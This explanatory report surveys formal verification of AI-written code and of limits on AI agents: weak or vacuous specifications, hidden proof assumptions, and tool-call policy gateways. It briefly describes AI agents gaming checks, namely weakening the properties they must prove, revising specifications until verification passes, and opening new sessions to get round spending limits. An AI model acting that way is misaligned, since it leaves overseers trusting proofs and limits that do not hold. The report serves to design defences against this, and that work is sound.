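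The other 98.1% were not necessarily vacuous. The test fails a useful postcondition if the model writes it out in full instead of referring to a named definition, and it passes a worthless one that refers to a definition that is always true. A clearer figure is that 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had checked, for example, that these programs would finish, but not that they gave the right answers. The example in the prompt had no postcondition either, so Claude may have copied its form.

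Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that requires a postcondition that refers to the specification. In one set of tasks, 124 of the 1,080 fully verified Rust programs it produced failed hidden tests, and in another, 229 of 1,545 failed. Some of these failures may have come from the translation into Rust or from the tests.

Their most worrying result comes from 1,316 programs that Dafny had verified and that passed the hidden tests. The researchers checked the preconditions and turned each postcondition into a small program to test whether it accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. Only 535 programs (41%) passed every check. In most of the other cases, the code would work and the proof would be valid, so people could find the problem only by reading the specification closely.

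People's opinions of AI-written specifications are more favourable. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated specifications of 14 functions for clarity and accuracy, and gave those from the AI system SpecSyn about the same scores as the reference versions. The AI's specifications may well have been good, but the students were not looking for planted errors, so we don't know whether they would have noticed bad ones.

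### Assumptions inside a passing proof

Even when a specification is correct, its proof can rest on unproved facts, which Verus users mark with `assume`. In *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) used Claude to verify a doubly linked list, in which each item points to the items before and after it. Such lists are hard to verify because the links in the two directions must always agree.

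Claude's first version contained 75 `assume` statements. Over several rounds, with a person pointing out what it had missed, Claude reduced them to 11. All 11 concerned the same unproved connection between following links through the list and counting positions in it. Verus's final report showed 45 items verified and no errors. An engineer who read only that line would not know about the 11 assumptions.

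Counting the assumptions isn't enough either, because a weak specification leaves less to prove and so less to assume. The researchers' first attempt, written by hand, had only nine assumptions, but it specified little more than that positions in the list were within range. Claude's version covered all eight operations and had an invariant with 12 parts.

Agents also explain their proofs in ordinary language, and the explanation may not match the proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines the written paper and Lean proof that OpenAI released to show that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean proof establishes the theorem, but they show that it does not follow the written paper's argument at every step. One estimate in the written paper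 requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five. Another bound uses different quantities and a different argument in the two versions.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that Lean has not checked the written proof, though they do not claim that the proof is wrong. They illustrate this with a much simpler theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a false proof, based on the wrong factors, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The chatbot instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted it might conclude that the original argument was sound.

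There is a proof that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers every possible text, including hopelessly ambiguous ones, and a person can still check one page of requirements. The lesson for engineers is to review the formal statement itself rather than the agent's summary of it.

### The claim that the bottleneck has moved

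Tolmach and Klaus argue that, as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. Their example is a queue shared by several threads. Before anyone can prove it correct, somebody has to decide whether "correct" means that it never corrupts memory, that items leave in the order they arrived, or that one stalled thread cannot block the rest. They must also decide whether to assume that the computer can run out of memory, and which operations to treat as a single step.

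In several studies, AI did badly at writing formal specifications and statements that match what they are meant to describe. Researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ model of the code that keeps copies of the Etcd database in agreement. It returned essentially the model from the original paper on the algorithm, which had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such specifications scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the real program. In another study, an agent wrote graduate-level mathematical statements in Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of them, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

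These figures support the claim that AI can write a specification that looks right but isn't. They don't measure how people now divide their time between specifications and proofs. Proofs can still take effort, and many of Wesselink and colleagues' Dafny algorithms took hours or days and needed human intervention. Which step is the bottleneck also depends on the property. Anthropic could generate its no-crash theorems from existing tests, but a company has to write its own spending rules.

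Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, explains why the remaining work is hard to delegate or check. When someone reports a bug, others can run the program on the same input and see it fail. A claim of verification covers every input, and a mistake in the definitions, the model of the machine or the prover could undermine it. People don't need to review the proof, but they do need to review those other parts, which are often hard to read.

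Keles adds that people used to trust verified software partly because of who made it. Researchers spent years on seL4 and CompCert, staked their reputations on them, and had other experts examine the work. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, and experts cannot examine all of it that closely.

Keles is right that a bug report is easier to check, but it establishes much less. A company cannot conclude from a lack of bug reports that its spending limit holds. Keles remains very optimistic about formal verification and objects mainly to people using the word "verified" without saying what they verified.

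### Testing the specification

Since people are poor at judging specifications by reading them, engineers should also test them. One way is to run postconditions on right and wrong answers, as Vempaty and colleagues do. For the spending service, an engineer could list acceptable and unacceptable runs, then check whether the rule accepts the first group and rejects the second. This test would show that the rule about what each request read wrongly accepts the run that ends at 120, but only if someone thinks to include that run.

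Engineers can also break the code on purpose to see whether the proof fails, an approach called mutation testing. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI models by giving them a requirement and a faulty program. Verification should fail if the specification matches the requirement, so the AI should not keep revising the specification until verification passes. DeepMind's researchers used the same principle when they put old bugs back into their test versions of Signal's code.

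If the engineer removed the check from the spending service, a request for 60 could go through when the total was already 60, and even the weak rule would fail. If the engineer removed the lock instead, the weak rule would still hold, which should prompt the engineer to ask why a rule about overspending doesn't need the lock. Mutation testing therefore depends on which faults people or agents choose to introduce.

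*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes an automatic test for contradictory assumptions. The software replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one and runs the same proof again. If Lean still accepts the proof, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other. The developers added this test after such a contradiction turned up in a formal statement about Fresnel integrals. That statement had already passed a check for faithfulness, in which it was translated back into ordinary mathematics.

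| Method | The rule about what each request read | The contradictory precondition | A bug in the proof checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try acceptable and unacceptable runs | Finds the problem if someone includes two simultaneous requests | Finds it, because the precondition rejects acceptable payments | No help |
| Break the code on purpose | Finds it if someone removes the lock | Finds it, because every broken version passes | No help |
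| Replace the conclusion | No help | Finds it | No help |
| Use a second proof checker | No help | No help | Finds it unless both checkers have the same bug |

An engineer may not be able to write a rule but can usually say whether a particular run is acceptable. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents software that uses this ability. The software starts with many possible formulas and shows the user a run that some of them allow and others forbid. Each answer eliminates every formula inconsistent with it. For the spending service, one question about the run that ends at 120 would distinguish `always(spent ≤ 100)` from the weaker rule.

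This suits what people seem to be good at, since the user judges events and the software handles the logic. It also fits Dyer and colleagues' finding that forbidden examples can help. But the researchers' illustration uses a simulated teacher that knows the right answers. Real users will sometimes be wrong or undecided, and one wrong answer could eliminate the correct formula.

### Reducing what people have to trust

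Other remedies reduce the number of things besides the specification that could be wrong. Keles describes a tool called comparator, which is becoming the standard way to validate new Lean proofs. It checks that a proof establishes the statement in a separate trusted file, so an agent cannot weaken the theorem unnoticed. People still have to make sure the trusted file is correct.

When engineers prove properties of compiled machine code, as Anthropic and DeepMind did, they no longer have to trust the compiler or the model of the programming language. Keles thinks this solves only a small part of the problem, because people must still trust the models of the processor and the operating system. Proofs about machine code would not help with either of the faulty spending specifications, which would be just as wrong when applied to machine code.

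Keles would also like people to name the property they have proved and what they had to trust, instead of calling software "formally verified". For the spending service, the claim might be that the total never exceeds 100 for any number of requests, provided the lock works and no other code writes to `spent`. A manager who has never used a proof assistant could read that and ask whether the agent has a second account.

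## What AI developers can verify now and what they would need

AI developers can already check much of the code around a model and put firm limits on what an agent does, but they can prove far less about the model itself.

### Agent code

In late September 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, announced 16 sets of bug fixes for Anthropic's agent-building kit that had taken little human effort. According to Tolmach and Klaus, he gave Claude Opus 5.5 a couple of short prompts, and the model formalised the code in Lean and sometimes in TLA+.

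The number of states a model checker has to explore can grow very quickly. *The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of computers that have to elect a leader. A model with three computers has 38 reachable states, but one with nine has more than a million, so engineers who want quick answers have to keep their models small.

An AI-written model also has to match the code, and often it doesn't. Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI's TLA+ model of ZooKeeper, a service that helps groups of computers coordinate. The model stored the votes each server received in a set, so if another server switched its vote from A to B, the set would hold both. The real program replaces the old vote with the new one. A checker could then report a bug that the program doesn't have, or miss one that it does. A false report wastes some of a developer's time before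 they find they can't reproduce it, but a missed bug is worse because nothing draws attention to it.

Developers can catch some of these mismatches by running the model and the program on the same inputs, as AWS does with Cedar. They can also move the proof closer to the code, for example by writing it in Verus, where the specification, proof and program share one language. Reasonable, the company where Mészáros and colleagues work, has AI software that turns TLA+ models into Verus proofs. The software produced more than 3,000 proofs from over 16,000 pairs of models and properties, so most pairs did not yield a proof.

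Michael Denyer has packaged Cherny's approach as Pi's *agent-formal-verify*, an add-on for several coding agents. The agent uses TLA+ to check the timing of threads, Lean for arithmetic and Kani for Rust functions. It also uses mutation testing, and bases some of the mistakes it introduces on bugs the developers have already fixed. When it finds a counterexample, it traces the failure to particular lines of code, works out whether the product's normal settings could trigger it, and tries to reproduce it. Its report must include the assumptions, the bounds and any unfinished proofs. In late November 2026 developers were downloading the add-on about 2,500 times a month, though many of them may have tried it only once.

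In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) at GitHub let agents choose the properties as well as prove them. The agents proved more than 1,200 theorems about three codebases and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. The bugs are better evidence that the approach is useful than the number of theorems, because an agent that picks its own properties can pick easy ones.

Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, welcomed the attention that followed Cherny's post but rejected the idea that formal methods would solve agent-written software once and for all, partly because TLA+ can't express every property. Engineers can use it to state that every run eventually produces a leader, but not that a new election remains possible from any state, because that is a claim about alternative futures. People overseeing an agent might want to state a property of the second kind, such as that a safe shutdown remains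 possible whatever the agent has done so far.

The large software proofs that AI laboratories have published, such as Anthropic's no-crash proofs and DeepMind's work on Signal, mostly concern code that other people wrote. The same techniques would suit a laboratory's own sandboxes and the servers that hold its model weights. A laboratory can also hire experts whom most companies can't. Dino Distefano, who had worked on Infer at Facebook, co-wrote Anthropic's announcement.

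### Rules for an agent's tool calls

A company can also limit its agents without proving anything about their code. AWS introduced AgentCore Policy in late 2025 and made it generally available in March 2026. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks every call and blocks those the company's rules don't allow. Security and compliance staff can write these rules without changing the agent, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The rules are written in Cedar, for which developers report typical decision times below a millisecond, according to AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe*.

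A Cedar rule applies to one request at a time. It can block any single payment above 100, but it can't keep the total below 100, because Cedar has no record of earlier payments. In the summer of 2026, AWS released Dogwood, a language that adds conditions about what the agent has already done. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an easy mistake in writing such conditions, the same one that let the spending service exceed its limit.

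Suppose the limit is $5,000 and an agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at once. A rule can add up the transfers that have finished or the ones the agent has requested:

| Transfer | Total finished | Total requested, including this transfer |
|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | $2,000 |
| Second | $0 | $4,000 |
| Third | $0 | $6,000 |

In Dogwood, changing a single word turns a rule based on finished transfers, which allows all three, into one based on requests, which refuses the third.

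Counting requests is safer, but it can block transfers that are within the limit, because refused and failed requests count too. In this example the agent has moved $4,000, so another $500 would be within the limit, but the rule now counts $6,500 and blocks the request. If the agent keeps trying, each attempt adds to the count, and the agent stays locked out until enough of its old requests fall outside the rule's time window.

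### From plain language to policy

Most companies already have rules like these in ordinary documents. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains how its AI software translates them:

1. It splits the document into separate rules, each about particular tools.
2. It sets aside any rule that Dogwood can't express or the gateway can't enforce.
3. It translates the others, using the names and data types in the agent's list of tools.
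4. A compiler checks each translation. If it finds an error, the AI tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

The company then gets each policy beside the sentence it came from, and someone has to decide whether the two match. The compiler can't do this, because it only checks that the policy is well formed and uses names that exist. A policy limiting refunds to $2,500 compares 2,500 with whatever number the refund tool receives. If the tool works in cents, the real limit is $25. The policy for a running total is harder to review because it is a nested formula with variables for amounts and points in time. A compliance officer who wrote the original sentence might not be able to read the formula.

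AWS advises people to make their sentences more exact before translating them, by stating whether a limit applies to attempts or successes, what period it covers, and whether "three transfers an hour" means three per customer or three per account. An engineer writing a specification by hand must answer the same questions, but here people can answer them without knowing formal logic.

The objection about unprovable properties applies to only some of the rules that AWS sets aside. One requires agents to act in the customer's best financial interest, which isn't a condition on any tool call. AWS recommends handling it through training, instructions and evaluation. Another bans wire transfers at weekends. Dogwood can't express that rule either, but only because it can't check the day of the week, a feature its developers could add.

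Some policies also depend on an AI classifier. For example, one rule blocks a call to file a dispute if the classifier's confidence that the text contains a US Social Security number is above a threshold. The gateway applies the threshold the same way every time, but the classifier can still miss a number.

AWS also offers automated reasoning checks on a chatbot's answers, which use a solver to check each answer against the company's rules. The software has to translate both the rules and the answer into logic, and it can get the meaning wrong in either translation. A tool call is easier to check because it already consists of a name and a set of values.

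### What the gateway does not cover

Dogwood's memory lasts for one session, and AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that the caller chooses the session's identifier. An agent that can open its own sessions could therefore spend up to the limit in each one. The longest time window is 24 hours, which rules out a monthly budget. Changing a temporal policy also ends open sessions, and new ones start with an empty history. If a company tightened its spending limit at noon, the morning's payments would no longer count. A company that needs a firm overall limit should enforce it in the payment service.

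Blocking bad calls as they arrive is also different from proving beforehand that a policy prevents some outcome. AWS has tools that can analyse Cedar policies in this way, but they don't work on Dogwood's conditions about the past. Teams can run a policy in a mode that only logs its decisions, but this shows only what the policy would do to the calls that occur during the run.

NVIDIA is adopting the policy language Cedar for OpenShell, its sandbox for AI agents. One reason, according to *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026), is that comparing two Cedar policies is decidable, so an administrator could always use a program to find out whether a new policy allows anything the old one didn't. NVIDIA also has a policy prover that either shows an agent's permissions stay within a set boundary or gives a specific action that crosses it. An administrator can judge one action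 much more easily than they can work out how two policies differ by reading them.

In December 2026 AWS previewed Greenlight, which may restore some of the analysis that Dogwood lacks. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a language model drafts rules from a company's documents and records of past tool calls. A solver then checks for conflicts between rules and for ways an agent could reach anything outside its approved access. Before accepting a change, a team can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. Delta Air Lines and the mortgage technology firm LoanLogics plan to use Greenlight, but it is too early for results.

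In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the industry analyst Frank Dickson says that the solver considers every order in which an agent could call its tools, and praises AWS for documenting the assumptions behind each verdict. The solver's analysis assumes, for example, that tools return accurate reports of what they did, so it doesn't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". It also gives no definite answer to some questions.

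### Numerical code

AI models run on GPU kernels, small programs that a graphics chip executes on thousands of threads at once. Engineers and AI agents rewrite kernels to make them faster. The main property to verify is that the fast kernel gives the same answer as a slow, simple version for every input. This property is easy to state because the simple version usually exists already.

Rounding makes it harder to define when two programs compute the same result, because the order in which a computer adds floating-point numbers can change the total. Fast kernels often use a different order, so a correct one can fail a test for exact equality. Developers usually allow a small difference instead, but the test can then miss a real error that falls within that tolerance.

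Mirage, a research tool that searches for faster kernels, avoids the problem by ignoring rounding. It runs both versions of a kernel on random whole numbers in modular arithmetic, where counting restarts from 0 at a chosen prime. Suppose somebody replaced (x + 1)² with x² + 1. The two differ by 2x, so if the prime is 101, they agree only when x is 0. One random test has a 1 in 101 chance of missing the error, and three tests have a chance of about one in a million. Developers don't have to write annotations, but the method works only for certain operations, gives very strong evidence instead of a proof, and doesn't check for rounding errors or overflow.

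Threads can also interfere with each other. GPUVerify looks for data races by modelling two arbitrary threads, which is enough because any race involves just two. It doesn't show that the kernel calculates the right answer. Most checks on a kernel's source code also don't cover errors introduced by the compiler. Developers can look for these by comparing each program before and after compilation, which is less work than proving that the compiler translates every program correctly.

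### Trained networks

To see how a verifier checks a trained network's robustness to small changes in its input, consider a tiny network with two inputs that approves a request when `d` is above 0:

`h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)`

`h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)`

`d = 2h₁ − h₂ + 1`

When `x₁` is 1 and `x₂` is 0.5, `d` is 0.5 and the network approves. To show that it still approves if each input changes by up to 0.1, a verifier has to cover every `x₁` from 0.9 to 1.1 and every `x₂` from 0.4 to 0.6.

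The simplest method calculates a range for each step. `h₁` must be between 0.3 and 0.7, and `h₂` between 1.3 and 1.7. At the worst ends of these ranges, `d` would be 0.6 − 1.7 + 1 = −0.1, so the proof fails. This is a false alarm, because the lowest `h₁` needs `x₁` to be 0.9 while the highest `h₂` needs it to be 1.1. A more careful method keeps the formulas and simplifies them to `d = x₁ − 3x₂ + 1`, which is never below 0.1 in this region. The network is therefore robust to changes of 0.1, but not to changes of 0.2, because inputs of 0.8 and 0.7 make `d` equal to −0.3.

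The formulas simplify because `x₁ − x₂` and `x₁ + x₂` stay positive throughout the region. When a value could be positive or negative, the verifier may have to consider both signs, and each such unit can double the number of cases. With 300 such units there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, so a practical verifier has to avoid splitting most units into cases.

In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues used a solver called Reluplex to check properties of the neural networks in ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. The system used 45 networks, each with 300 rectified linear units (ReLUs). An aviation expert could state the properties, such as that the network should advise a sharp right turn if another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. Some checks took many hours and a few ran out of time.

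Researchers have compared verifiers at an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which has won repeatedly, runs on GPUs and can prove robustness for some image classifiers with millions of weights. Language models are far larger, and the properties developers care about are also harder to specify. A picture still shows the same thing if every pixel changes slightly, but no similar measure of distance separates a harmless rewording of a prompt from one that changes what the user is asking for. Nobody has written honesty as a range of inputs and a set of allowed outputs, which is the form these verifiers need.

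Developers who can state a property may still state it in the wrong units. For example, if they divide distances by 60,000 feet before giving them to a network, 30,000 feet becomes 0.5, and a rule about inputs "above 30,000" is vacuous because no real input is that large. Vehicle, a specification language for machine learning, lets developers write the rule in feet and define the conversion separately. It can turn one specification into a query for a network verifier, a statement for the proof assistant Agda, or a penalty to use in training. Training with the penalty encourages compliance with the rule but doesn't guarantee it. Developers also have to learn Vehicle, and evidence of how well they learn it is hard to find.

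### Six requirements for the tools

The experience of other engineers suggests what AI developers would need from these tools:

| Requirement | Finding behind it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse of existing tests and documents | Anthropic turned fuzz tests into theorems, while BAE's engineers had no requirements they could turn directly into contracts | Met for crashes, and partly for tool-call rules |
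| Ordinary languages | ShardStore's engineers took over models written in Rust | Partly met: people can write rules in English but have to check them in Dogwood |
| Fast feedback | Meta's developers fixed over 70% of warnings they got during code review and almost none from an overnight list | Met for tool calls and small models, but not for large networks |
| Concrete counterexamples | Developers at Rockwell Collins used them to correct their own designs | Met by model checkers and NVIDIA's policy prover |
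| Automatic proof repair | Most changes to AWS's verified authorisation engine broke a proof | Agents can do it, but nobody has years of experience with it |
| A readable list of assumptions | A Verus proof passed with 11 unproved assumptions | Met by a few tools |

Developers can get some of the benefit of ordinary languages by hiding the logic from people. Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* reports that Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, uses the solver cvc5 to analyse specifications and generate tests. This works as long as nobody has to review a formula, but somebody does have to review the formula for a rule that limits an agent. Example runs would probably help that reviewer more than another English paraphrase.

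Fast checks are most useful if they keep running. Eisele put TLA+ and Lean checks beside ordinary Java tests so that one inventory rule would still be enforced after the conversation with the coding agent ended. The checks would then reject a later agent's change if it broke the rule, even if the agent didn't know the rule existed.

Automatic repair needs a safeguard like Wesselink and colleagues' locked contracts, so that an agent can't weaken the properties it is meant to prove. With Denyer's add-on, the agent records what each existing model guarantees before editing it, then compares the new version with that record.

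The compression program lean-zip shows why the list of assumptions matters. One of its main theorems, reproduced on kirancodes.me, applies only to data smaller than a gigabyte, a condition that is easy to leave out of a summary. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that 105 million fuzzing runs found only two bugs, both in parts the proofs didn't cover. With a short list of those parts, a tester would have known where to look first.

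The findings in the table come from storage engineers, app developers, aerospace firms and security researchers. Studies of AI developers using these tools are hard to find for any of the six requirements. AI developers may react differently, since many are used to judging a model by its average score, while a single bad case is enough to violate a specification. Dogwood would make a good first experiment. Researchers could show AI developers English spending rules with their translations, a few of which wrongly count finished transfers instead of requests, and see how many of the faulty translations the developers approve. Half the participants could also see the run with three simultaneous transfers.
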